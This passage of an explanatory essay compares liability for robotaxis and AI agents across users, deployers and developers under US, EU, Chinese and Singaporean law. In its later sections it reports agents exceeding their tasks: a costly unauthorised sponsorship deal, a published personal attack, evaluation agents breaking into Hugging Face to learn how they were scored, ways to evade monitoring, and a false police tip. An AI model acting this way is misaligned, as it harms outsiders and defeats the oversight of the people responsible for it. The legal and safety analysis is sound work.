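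The objection about consent is harder to answer. Before adult volunteers ride in a demonstration car, Shenzhen's draft requires them to have insurance and to sign an agreement after the company has explained the risks. A cyclist beside that car takes some of the same risk, but the only warning is a roadside sign. In San Francisco, the county transportation authority asked the state in January 2023 to reject Waymo's request to operate commercially throughout the city. It described unplanned stops lasting from minutes to hours, many of them on streets with public transport or a record of serious crashes. The state could overrule the city, and within months it had allowed round-the-clock commercial service. Some residents responded by putting traffic cones on the cars' bonnets, which immobilised them.

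The usual reply is that nobody consents individually to learner drivers or heavier lorries either. Elected legislators set the conditions and everyone shares the road. If Waymo's figures are right, people would also be hurt if the cars were refused, although nobody can identify them. This is a good answer to the demand that every pedestrian should have a veto, but it is less convincing when the elected local government objected and had no power to refuse.

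Surveys suggest that many people would accept driverless cars under certain conditions. In a 2026 poll by Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, 81 percent of Americans were concerned about sharing the road with the cars, but 61 percent said minimum government safety requirements would address their concerns. Researchers at Berkeley found that 51 percent of pedestrians and cyclists in San Francisco trusted the cars, compared with 72.5 percent of people who rode in them. Passengers may trust the cars more because they know them better, or because people who distrust the cars don't ride in them. Either way, a regulator that listens mainly to passengers will overestimate how much pedestrians and cyclists trust the cars.

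## The user who gives an agent its task

Under the California DMV's definition, a robotaxi passenger enters a destination but does not switch on the automated driving system; the operator does. Someone who types "book me a flight to Toronto on Friday" into a software agent and presses start both chooses the destination and switches on the system.

The difference between a passenger and an operator matters because a passenger owes almost nothing after a crash, while an operator may be the person to sue. In a robotaxi the two are easy to tell apart, since a company owns the car, holds the permit and decides whether the car is fit to leave the depot. An agent's user makes more of the decisions about how it operates. The user may connect the agent to an email account, give it a card number and choose whether it can pay without asking. A passenger's destination is also more precise than most goals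 given to an agent. A car that drives to the wrong airport has plainly failed, but an agent can pursue the right goal in a way its user would never have chosen.

In March 2026, *The New York Times* reported that Sebastian Heyneman had asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. *Acting with AI* (Yao 2026) recounts that, while he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to pay 24,000 francs, about 31,000 dollars, for a corporate sponsorship. When Heyneman said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. He took no more part in the negotiation than a sleeping taxi passenger takes in the driving, but unlike a passenger, he had sent the agent to deal with strangers on his behalf.

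### Users who approve, and businesses that profit

A user who approves each step resembles a safety driver, but a safety driver has to notice danger while the car keeps moving, whereas an agent that needs approval stops and waits. That makes the user more like Germany's technical supervisor, though the supervisor must have an engineering qualification and an agent's user usually needs only an account.

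A business that runs an agent for its own profit resembles the keeper. Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refunds. The shop pays for it, decides which accounts it can access, and can switch it off if it makes too many mistakes. The usual reasons for making a keeper pay first apply quite well, because the shop profits from the agent, controls its use and can budget for its errors.

They apply less well to someone with a monthly subscription. That person also pays for the agent and decides when to use it but, unlike a private car owner in Germany, does not have to buy insurance. An uninsured private user could have to pay for a stranger's entire loss.

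### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks agents by how much they involve the user. Its five levels are separate from the SAE levels for cars, but on both scales a higher number means the human does less. The paper treats the level as a design choice rather than a measure of ability, so the same model with the same tools can work at any of the five.

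Their example is a request to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. At Level 1 the user opens a browser and the agent suggests search terms. At Level 3 the agent writes the research plan and the user comments on it. At Level 5 the user receives a finished report, including the data analysis, and can intervene only by shutting the agent down.

Feng and colleagues describe these roles without assigning legal responsibility to them. The vehicle rules suggest what could follow from each:

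| Level and role | What the user does | Nearest vehicle role | What the user would answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help | Driver of a Level 2 car | The result, unless the tool was defective |
| 2. Collaborator | Shares the work and can take over at any time | Safety driver | Their own steps, and errors they could readily see in the agent's |
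| 3. Consultant | Gives preferences and feedback, but may be unable to take over | Remote assistant in California | Wrong information or careless instructions |
| 4. Approver | Resolves blockers and signs off consequential actions | Technical supervisor in Germany | Specific actions they understood and approved |
| 5. Observer | Reads the activity log and can only switch the agent off | Passenger, or keeper if the agent works for their business | Choosing to run it, and leaving it on after a warning |

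The user keeps some responsibility even at the highest level of autonomy, because someone chose that level. In February 2026 a software maintainer reported that a coding agent had published a personal attack on him after its code was rejected. As Yao describes the case, the person running the agent had given it minimal instructions, let it find bugs, reply to people and write a blog, and had not reviewed the post. That person was close to being an observer. They could not have corrected a post they hadn't seen, but they could have required approval before the agent published anything.

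The levels also describe whole products better than individual steps in a task. An agent may consult its user about the choice of hotel, ask for approval to pay, and then email the hotel without asking anyone. Yao would therefore classify the step that caused the harm. This seems the better approach for a court, since a product that is generally Level 3 may have sent the harmful email at Level 5.

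Feng and colleagues propose that outside bodies issue "autonomy certificates" that set the highest level at which an agent may operate. A certificate would cover a particular model, set of tools and environment, and a developer who added a tool would have to renew it. Similarly, a manufacturer in California must modify its driverless permit if it changes the operating conditions. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts the five levels, cites the SAE scale as evidence that such rankings can support regulation.

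But the proposed test measures how much help an agent needs, while a court would want to know how much control the user had. An evaluator first runs the agent without help, then adds user involvement until the agent succeeds often enough. An agent that succeeds without help therefore counts as Level 5, even if its designers made it ask the user before every payment.

### What users do when an agent asks permission

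The best figures come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which compared new and experienced users of Claude Code, the company's agent for writing software. At the time, the default settings required users to approve each action. New users had switched to full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions of experience had done so in over 40 percent.

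Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for beginners, probably because they had changed how they supervised it. Someone who approves every step has little need to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong. The median turn lasted only 45 seconds, but the longest turns grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026. According to Anthropic, people now use Claude Code for an average of 20 hours a week, which is a long time to pay close attention.

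By August, Anthropic had found that users accepted 97 percent of requests to carry out an individual action, according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless, so that figure alone proves little. The company therefore had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a plainly dangerous command.

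Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the dangerous command. Testers caught about 17 percent of these commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. An automated check that Anthropic calls auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

Human approval added almost nothing to the automated check. Auto mode alone would have let 116 of the 1,053 commands go ahead, and the testers stopped only six of those.

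Anthropic was making the case for its own product, and the testers were working in a practice environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. People may be more careful with their own files, but a quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks bypassed. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because different kinds of users may choose each mode, but it does not suggest that manual approval protects people better.

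The decline over a session also resembles what psychologists found when they put people in simulated automated cars. Software developers ought to understand these requests better than most people. Someone using an agent to manage a pension might click more carefully but would understand less of what the agent was asking.

### When an approval should count

A company could ask its users to approve everything and then use those approvals to blame them whenever something went wrong. If the law accepted this, a user could answer for a command that about 19 out of 20 people would have missed at the same point in a session. The user would be a moral crumple zone, taking the blame despite having very little control. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. A developer that knows this cannot easily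 claim that it relied on the user to catch a dangerous command.

Approvals can still be meaningful. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for individual actions. They may reject a plan simply because they prefer another, so the figure does not show that they would spot a dangerous one. But it does show that people make real choices when they are asked rarely and about their goals.

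Yao would require an agent to describe an action and get confirmation before doing anything irreversible, financially significant, legally important or likely to affect someone else. If Heyneman had seen and approved a message giving the price of the sponsorship, he would have had little reason to complain. But Feng and colleagues note that an agent may not reliably recognise which actions are consequential. For example, an otherwise routine message to a business contact becomes consequential if it includes the words "we agree to sponsor".

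A spending limit avoids part of this problem, because software can enforce it without understanding the negotiation. It also gives a court something clear to examine. A user who sets a limit of 500 francs has decided how much to risk, and a deployer whose agent commits the user to 24,000 has failed to respect that decision. The limit has to cover promises as well as card payments, though, or the agent could still have accepted the sponsorship without making a payment.

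Under Yao's proposal, a user who knowingly puts an agent into an autonomous mode, where it acts without asking for approval, may bear a larger share of the fault, provided the warning was specific and proportionate to the risk. Claude Code's setting for skipping all checks has the word "dangerously" in its name, so a professional developer who chooses it can hardly claim to have been unaware of the risk.

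But on 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans, and in late October it announced the same change for most Claude apps. Users who never opened the settings did not knowingly give up the chance to refuse an action. If the automated check then lets a harmful action through, their failure to click "no" is a poor reason to blame them, because they never had the option.

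### Contracts that nobody read

American law already covers many ordinary purchases made through software agents. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law that every state except New York has adopted, defines an electronic agent as a program that someone uses to start an action or respond to records without review by a person. Under section 14, as enacted by the Massachusetts Legislature in *Automated transactions; contracts*, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or saw the terms. An electronic agent and a person can also form a contract. California's Civil Code, as reproduced by FindLaw, contains the same rule.

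Section 14 establishes that a contract is possible, but not whom it binds. The notes published with the model law are fairly clear on that point. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, they explain that electronic agents bind the person who uses them, and that the intention a contract requires "flows from the programming and use of the machine". This makes good sense for an old-fashioned ordering system that buys more paper when stock falls below a set level, because the company that wrote the rule intended the purchase.

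With newer agents, one party usually does the programming and another uses the agent. Proskauer, a law firm, imagines a user who asks for running shoes under 100 dollars and gets a pair from Britain for 250 pounds. Neither the developer nor the user intended to buy that pair. Under UETA, the shop would still have a good argument that the user is bound, because it received an ordinary order and had no way of knowing about the price limit.

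The outsider can hold the person who put the machine to use responsible, as with the keeper of a car in Germany. However, section 14 covers only contracts, so it would not make the user pay for a stranger's deleted files or damaged reputation. The federal statute on electronic signatures is also stricter than the notes to UETA, because it upholds an electronic agent's contract only if the agent's action is "legally attributable" to the person it would bind.

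Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* explains that UETA lets an individual avoid some automated transactions if they had no opportunity to prevent or correct an error, and that companies cannot remove this right in their terms. This is one reason many shopping agents still ask for confirmation before they buy. These prompts can already have legal effect, because a user who had a proper chance to correct the order may lose the right to cancel it.

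This right, in Section 10 of the model law, protects only an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with someone else's electronic agent, such as a person who types 11 instead of 1 on a shop's website. The mistake with the British shoes was made by the buyer's own agent, so the buyer would have to persuade a court to treat that error as theirs. They would also have to tell the shop promptly and must not have benefited from the purchase, so they could lose the right by wearing the shoes.

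### Two chatbots that promised money

Two well-known rulings seem to conflict over whether a company is responsible for its chatbot's promises. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot said Moffatt could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the airline did not allow applications after the journey, as another page on its site explained.

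In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal member took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was simply part of the website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to trust one part of the site less than another. The tribunal awarded Moffatt the 650.88 Canadian dollars he had paid above the reduced fare, for a total of 812.02 with interest and fees.

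In June 2025, a man in China asked a general-purpose AI application about university admissions, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, it again answered that the campus was real and generated a promise to pay him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. After he gave it the university's own admissions information, it generated a reply that acknowledged the error and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan and lost.

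The law firm Gowling WLG's Ivy Liang dates the ruling to January 2026. It came slightly earlier, since the court announced on 29 December 2025 that the judgment had become final, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026). The court's reasoning on the promise, as reported in 浙江法治报's *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), had four parts:

- An AI system is not a legal person, so it cannot act as the company's agent, representative or messenger.
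- The company had not used the model as a tool to set or communicate its own intention to pay.
- Social expectations and business practice did not yet give the man good reason to rely on a randomly generated promise.
- Nothing showed that the company had ever agreed to be bound by what the model generated.

The court then considered whether the company should pay for the false information. It treated the application as a service, not a product, so the man had to prove fault. The company had displayed warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat itself, and had used common methods to improve accuracy, such as having the model look up documents before it answers. The man could not show that he had missed an application or lost any money.

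The rulings conflict less than their results suggest, because the two chatbots served different purposes. Air Canada put its chatbot on its website to tell customers about its fares, and the airline could be expected to know its own refund policy. The Chinese company offered a general tool that answered questions about almost anything, and had no particular knowledge of the university. It is also more reasonable for a traveller to believe an airline about a discount than for someone to believe an offer of 100,000 yuan in the middle of an argument.

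The legal claims also differed. The tribunal found negligent misrepresentation, meaning that Air Canada carelessly gave false information and Moffatt lost money by relying on it. It did not hold that the chatbot had made a contract for the airline. The Hangzhou court also considered a claim based on carelessness, but found neither carelessness nor a loss. Air Canada, by contrast, gave the tribunal neither information about what kind of chatbot it was using nor the contract terms on which it relied.

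A Hangzhou judge might well side with someone in Moffatt's position. An airline that uses a chatbot to quote its fares is arguably using a tool to communicate its own intention, which is what the Hangzhou court found missing. It would also be harder to find the customer's trust unreasonable. This is a guess, because no Chinese court appears to have decided such a case, and the Canadian decision comes from a small-claims tribunal whose rulings do not bind other courts.

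In both cases, though, the injured person was using a company's chatbot. When a user's own agent makes a promise to someone else, the user is in the company's position. The Hangzhou reasoning would only partly help Heyneman. He could argue that he never intended to sponsor anything. But he had used the agent to communicate with people in Davos, and a businessman who receives a serious sponsorship offer has more reason to believe it than a student quarrelling with a chatbot.

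### An employee, a contractor or a tool

Many legal scholars turn to agency law, the rules for when one person acts on behalf of another. The person who gives the task is the principal, and the agent can bind the principal by acting within the authority the principal gave. Ostensible authority may also bind the principal. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that it arises when the principal's words or conduct lead an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent had authority.

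The businessman in Davos could try this argument. Heyneman had let the agent contact people on his behalf, so it appeared to have authority to arrange meetings. It is more doubtful that it appeared to have authority to spend 24,000 francs. If a human assistant had made such an offer, the businessman would probably have called the assistant's boss to check.

Strictly speaking, software cannot be an agent in this sense because it cannot consent. As Riedl and Desai explain in *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), the legal relationship requires the agent to consent to act under the principal's control, and to act for the principal's benefit. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential American summary of the law from 2006, therefore treats programs as instruments of the people who use them, though it qualifies this with "at present".

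Treating software as a tool rather than an agent can make the user's position worse. A principal can escape a contract by showing that a human agent had neither real nor apparent authority to make it. A person who uses a tool has no such defence, because the tool's output is their own act. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes Simon Chesterman's argument that agency law stops being useful just when an AI system becomes hardest to control, since a principal is not liable for acts beyond the agent's authority. Treating software as an agent could therefore protect users at the expense of the people their agents deal with.

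Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that nobody should obtain a lower duty of care by replacing a human agent with an AI one. Because AI systems lack intentions, they say, the law should judge the people and companies behind them by objective standards, such as what a reasonable person would have done. Under their approach, a user could not escape a contract by saying they did not know what their agent was doing.

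This principle works well for a business that has replaced an employee with software. If a company would have to pay when a clerk emailed the customer list to the wrong address, it should still have to pay when software sends the email. The principle is less helpful for a private user who would never have employed anyone, because that user had no earlier duty to preserve. Ayres and Balkin also want to hold designers responsible for careless design and training, so their principle does not by itself determine how much of a loss the user should bear.

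Yao instead compares the user to someone who hires an independent contractor. An employer generally pays for harm an employee causes at work, because the employer controls how the work is done. A contractor's client usually does not, because the client specifies only the result. A user who asks for a speaking slot and goes to bed is more like the client, so responsibility for the agent's methods should fall mainly on the developer or deployer. If the agent abandons the task and pursues some other aim, Yao would free the user completely, just as an employer is not liable when an employee goes off on personal business.

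A court would use the agent's log to decide which comparison fits. It would check whether the user had set an overall goal, whether a chain of steps connected that goal to the harm, whether the harmful step was within the permissions granted, and whether the agent should have asked for confirmation first. In Heyneman's case, the sponsorship was a means to the goal he had set, so the agent had not departed from its task. But a general request for meetings did not authorise a five-figure payment.

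The contractor comparison is fairer to users, but it has two weaknesses. First, it comes from injury law, while the Davos dispute was about a promise. Whether Heyneman owed the businessman 24,000 francs depends on authority and reasonable belief, not on who controlled the agent's methods. Second, a human contractor can be sued and may carry insurance, but a software agent has no money. If the user isn't liable, an injured person can recover damages only if someone else is liable.

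Other scholars would spread the loss more widely. According to *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), Lior wants strict liability based on the employer's rule, possibly with several principals, including the developer and the deployer. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) argues that the law can use agency principles to attribute an AI system's conduct to people without making the system a legal person. Yao explains that California's AB 316 prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves merely by arguing that it acted autonomously. A user can still argue that they were careful, or that someone else was at fault.

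Kolt uses agency law mainly to understand the problems and doesn't claim that it applies directly. An agent may have information that its user lacks, interpret instructions too broadly, serve someone else's interests or pass work to further agents. Proskauer's example of divided loyalty is a shopping agent programmed by its developer to favour a partner shop even when another offers better value. With a human agent, the principal could withhold a bonus, check the work or threaten to sue. Kolt doubts that these remedies transfer well to AI agents, because financial rewards may not change how an AI agent works, it may act too fast for people to monitor, and nobody can fine it. The user can still switch it off, but changing how it makes decisions is largely up to the companies that built it.

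## The companies that build and run agents

Someone harmed by an agent will often do better to claim against the companies behind it than against its user. A driverless taxi may have only one such company behind it. Waymo develops the driving system, runs the fleet, employs the remote assistants and holds the permit, so it is both manufacturer and fleet operator. But a start-up that sells a travel-booking agent may rent the model from another company and write only a few pages of instructions for it.

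The model's developer most obviously corresponds to the car manufacturer, because only the developer can retrain the model. But a model cannot buy or delete anything until the deployer connects it to accounts. The deployer also sets its spending limits and decides when it must ask for approval. The deployer is therefore partly like a manufacturer, who assembles a car from other companies' parts, and partly like a fleet operator, who decides where and when the cars drive. The provider of a tool, such as a payment service, resembles a parts supplier if the deployer built the tool into the agent. A provider that just lets any agent log in is more like the owner of a road.

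Taxi companies combine the roles partly because a driving system depends on particular sensors, maps and remote staff, which makes it expensive to split the work. Permits are another reason, since California asks one manufacturer to vouch for both the car and the service. No authority asks anyone to vouch for a finished software agent, and a language model is much more general than a driving system. Its developer can sell access to thousands of businesses, many of which could switch to a competitor's model within days.

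Some companies both build and run agents. Anthropic develops the model behind Claude Code and also runs the product, so the comparison with Waymo fits well.

### Software as a product in the EU

The strictest of the new rules is the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024). Member states must bring it into national law by 9 December 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024). The injured person must prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that anyone was careless. Software counts as a product whether it runs on the user's device or in the cloud, but information does not. Someone who merely reads a wrong answer from a chatbot therefore probably has no claim under these rules.

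The directive makes an agent's manufacturer liable. The manufacturer can be a deployer that sells the agent under its own brand, even if other companies made every part, or a business that develops an agent for its own use, such as a shop that builds one to handle refunds. The model's developer is also liable, as the maker of a component, if a defect in the model made the agent defective. The developer can avoid liability by proving that the fault lay in the agent's design or in the deployer's instructions. That would be fairly easy to prove if the deployer had given the model access to a customer's whole disk to tidy one folder.

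A tool is also a component if the deployer builds it in or consents to its integration. Merely making a connection technically possible is not consent. If a user finds a calendar plug-in and connects it without the deployer's involvement, the claim for a defect in the plug-in is against its maker alone.

When several companies are liable, the injured person can claim the whole sum from any of them. American developers are covered too, because the directive also makes the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU liable. It is less clear who counts as the importer of a model that runs on servers in Virginia.

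The recitals, which explain how to read the directive, say that a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes. They also say that warnings cannot make a defective product safe, and that a manufacturer must account for misuse that results from a lack of concentration. Because people pay less attention as approval requests pile up, the last point would make it hard for a deployer whose agent asks constantly to blame the person who clicked "yes".

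The rules on evidence also help the claimant. Once she has made her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and even to compile a new document. The court must presume the product was defective if the company withholds that evidence, if the product did not comply with a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

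Another presumption covers technically complex cases. If proof would be excessively difficult despite disclosure, the claimant only has to show that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of the damage. Someone whose files an agent deleted would not have to explain how the model arrived at the command. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

The new rules apply only to products that reach the market after the deadline. Product Law Perspective (2026) notes that older products stay under the old rules unless a substantial modification or update brings them under the new ones. Where product safety law sets no other test, an update is substantial if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the first risk assessment did not foresee, and creates or increases a danger. Giving an old chatbot the power to make payments would probably qualify. A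 routine new version of the model might not, so for the first few years lawyers may argue over when a product reached the market or was last substantially changed.

Germany's government approved a bill for a new Product Liability Act in December 2025. The government has little freedom over the content, because member states may be neither stricter nor more lenient than the EU directive. The old German act capped liability for personal injury at 85 million euros, and the directive forbids such caps. Member states can still decide whether manufacturers of particular products may defend themselves by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time.

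### What the directive does not compensate

Legislators wrote the directive with injuries and broken property in mind. Only natural persons can claim, and only for certain kinds of harm.

| What a defective agent does | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| Switches off the heating in a private house, and the pipes burst | Yes, for the damage to the house |
| Deletes the only copy of someone's family photographs | Yes, for any financial loss, including the cost of recovering them |
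| Deletes photographs that a free backup restores | Probably not, because there is no financial loss |
| Deletes a shop's customer database | No, because the shop used the data professionally |
| Books a non-refundable flight on the wrong day | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Publishes someone's medical history | Not for the breach of privacy alone |

Agents mostly handle money, messages and business data, so much of the harm they do falls in the bottom half of this table. Sebastian Heyneman's unwanted sponsorship in Davos would fall there too. Victims can still rely on contract law, data protection law or negligence, but without the directive's presumptions.

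### California's ban on one defence

California's AB 316 stops companies and users from blaming an AI system's autonomy for the harm it caused. It has applied since 1 January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025) calls the law a "simple but powerful guardrail" and mentions cases in which AI had coaxed children into harming themselves.

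The ban is simple, but it does not create liability. The claimant still needs a ground for that, usually the general duty of care, under which people answer for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care in managing their property or themselves. The California Senate Judiciary Committee set out this duty in its analysis of the bill. The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted".

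The defendant may still dispute causation and foreseeability and argue that someone else was partly at fault. The section does not rank the developer, the deployer and the user, so each can blame the other two.

The exception for foreseeability could restore much of the old defence. Although a company can no longer argue that its agent acted on its own, it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. That claim can at least be tested against evidence. A jury may not believe it if the company's own tests had shown agents working around restrictions, or if a similar incident had already happened.

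This might discourage companies from testing, because a developer that tests thoroughly and publishes the results gives future claimants evidence. But failing to test a product that can act on other people's systems is itself good evidence of carelessness, and it leaves the company with nothing to show that it took care.

### Fault as the general rule in China

The Supreme People's Court's opinion of September 2026 makes fault the general rule, the opposite of the EU's approach. Under Article 3, courts judge fault by weighing how autonomous and transparent the system was, what risks it posed, what the developer and provider did to prevent harm, and how far the user could foresee and control it. Under Article 2, courts are to divide liability reasonably among developers, providers and users. They should take account of whether a model is general or specialised, and open or closed, because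 these differences affect how much control its developer has.

The opinion lists all the parties but does not rank them or specify how much each factor should count. A high degree of autonomy, for example, could mean that the deployer should have been more careful, that the user had less control, or both.

In *Legal Daily*, Sun Haoliang, a vice-president of Northwest University of Political Science and Law, explains the distinction behind the rules. Physical products such as driverless cars can injure people directly, so product liability applies. Generative AI mainly produces information, so liability depends on fault, and even a risky medical or financial application only raises the standard of care. A software agent does not fit this distinction well, because it has no body but can still empty an account. No statute makes its maker strictly liable, so a Chinese court would probably require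 fault. The owner of the deleted photographs would therefore have a harder case in China than in Germany.

Article 7 makes the provider of a generative AI service liable for harm to reputation, privacy and similar personal rights if it fails to act promptly after the victim notifies it. *China's Top Court Issues First AI Judicial Ruling Guidance* (Lv, 2026) quotes Si Yanli, a court official, as saying that providers can hardly foresee what users will enter and cannot review every result.

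That reasoning suits a chatbot that keeps repeating a false accusation, because the provider can stop it. It suits agents less well, because an agent may already have sent the money or deleted the file by the time a victim notifies the provider. Providers can also check an agent's actions before they happen, as Anthropic does with its auto mode.

People's Court Daily reports that members of the court's adjudication committee insisted companies could not take profits without bearing responsibility. They pointed to Article 1197 of the Civil Code, which makes an online service jointly liable with its user if the service knew or should have known about the user's infringement and did nothing. But the article was written for cases where users infringe other people's rights, so it is hard to apply when an agent does something its user never wanted.

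A defendant in a copyright case cannot escape liability merely because AI generated the material. Li Jian, a senior judge at the court, told China Youth Daily that liability should match each party's control and duty of care. Courts consider who supplied the training data, who profited and what each party contributed to the result. The same approach would suit agents, but the opinion prescribes it only for copyright.

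### Singapore's guidance for companies that use agents

On 22 January 2026, Singapore published guidance specifically about agents, advising organisations on how to deploy them responsibly, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Baker McKenzie's *Singapore governance framework for agentic AI launched* (2026) explains that an organisation should allocate responsibilities among developers, deployers, operators and end users. People must also be able to review, intercept or override what an agent does.

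The main safeguard is to limit the agent's tools, permissions and working environment before it starts. An agent that can read a calendar but not send invitations cannot invite the wrong person, even if it misreads its instructions.

CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* describes the framework as a guide to best practice. The framework does not determine who compensates an outsider. Writing down that the deployment team is responsible for permissions helps a company run its agent well, but an outsider who suffers a loss still has to rely on Singapore's ordinary law. A court might treat the guidance as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

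### What the terms of service shift to users

The companies also write rules in contracts that few users read. OpenAI's Terms of Use for American users, in the version that took effect in December 2024, require users to check whether output is accurate and suitable before relying on it. They limit OpenAI's total liability to 100 dollars or what the user paid in the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. A business user must also indemnify OpenAI against certain claims by outsiders, so it may have to cover OpenAI's costs if a stranger sues.

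Anthropic's consumer terms, as they stood in 2025, expressly refer to agents and make users responsible for actions that Claude takes on their behalf. They limit Anthropic's liability to six months' payments or 100 dollars, whichever is greater.

For someone who pays 20 dollars a month, the limits come to 240 and 120 dollars. If such terms had applied to Heyneman's agent, he could have recovered only a small part of the nearly 4,000 euros he spent, even after proving that the provider was at fault.

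Both companies have accepted more responsibility where customers demanded it. They promise to defend business customers against many copyright claims over what their models produce. BYD made a similar commercial choice when it promised to pay for parking accidents. The consumer terms for agents included no such promise for when an agent buys the wrong thing.

These terms bind only the people who accept them. The airline, the owner of a deleted file and the recipient of a libellous email did not accept them, so they can sue the provider for the full loss if the law gives them a claim. In the EU, a company cannot use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person under the directive, even if that person is its customer. But this protection covers only the harm in the upper half of the table.

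### Agents that left their tests

In several incidents in 2026, agents did things that no user had asked for, and no outside deployer was involved. These incidents are useful tests of responsibility because the developer itself had set the agents to work.

In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

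OpenAI trained the model, designed the test and ran the agents, so if Hugging Face suffered a loss, it would not have to work out which of three companies to sue. It would still need a legal ground for the claim. The EU directive would not provide one, because Hugging Face is a company and uses its data for professional purposes. In California, it would have to show that OpenAI had been careless, and OpenAI could not argue in its defense that the agents had acted on their own.

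California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleging it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026), the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. AB 316 leaves a defendant free to dispute this. OpenAI might also reply that the section concerns harm to "the plaintiff", and that the agents broke into Hugging Face's computers, not the state's.

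METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), which describes the system OpenAI used in July to watch its internal agents, may matter in the dispute. Two researchers found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn from rewards. OpenAI has since extended the monitoring. The gaps make it harder to argue that the company had done everything it reasonably could, though they do not prove that better monitoring would have stopped the attack.

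Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September in which its Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. It also criticised the models for discounting evidence that their surroundings were real and recklessly carrying on.

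If a human tester had received the same false information, the misconfiguration would excuse much of what they did. It does not excuse Anthropic at all, because the company was responsible both for the connection and for a model that ignored the signs of it. A victim would therefore not need to know which mattered more.

If different companies had made the two mistakes, a court would have to divide liability between them, because each could have prevented the harm. For example, if an outside laboratory had run the test and left the connection open, it would resemble a fleet operator that sent a car onto a closed road, and the developer would resemble the manufacturer of a car that failed to detect the barriers.

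The false tip to the Philadelphia police caused less damage but is harder to deal with under any of these laws. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted invented information to a police site about unsolved murders, and the tip was marked as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

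Nobody was injured and nothing was broken, so there was little to compensate. Punishment is also difficult, because an offence of knowingly giving the police false information requires someone who knew it was false, and apparently nobody at Anthropic did. But the consequences could have been serious if the tip had named a real person and a detective had believed it. The police mainly needed to hear about the false tip quickly. A robotaxi company in California has to report its crashes to the DMV under every type of permit, while the Philadelphia police depended on Anthropic to find the tip and tell them.

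Anthropic described this and other cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The DMV imposed the suspension after the Cruise crash, but Anthropic imposed this restriction on itself and can decide when to lift it.

CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission is investigating possible violations of consumer protection law. That law covers unfair and deceptive practices, so it is better suited to a case where a company misled customers about its safeguards than to one where a test harmed an outsider.

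### A test permit and a research exemption

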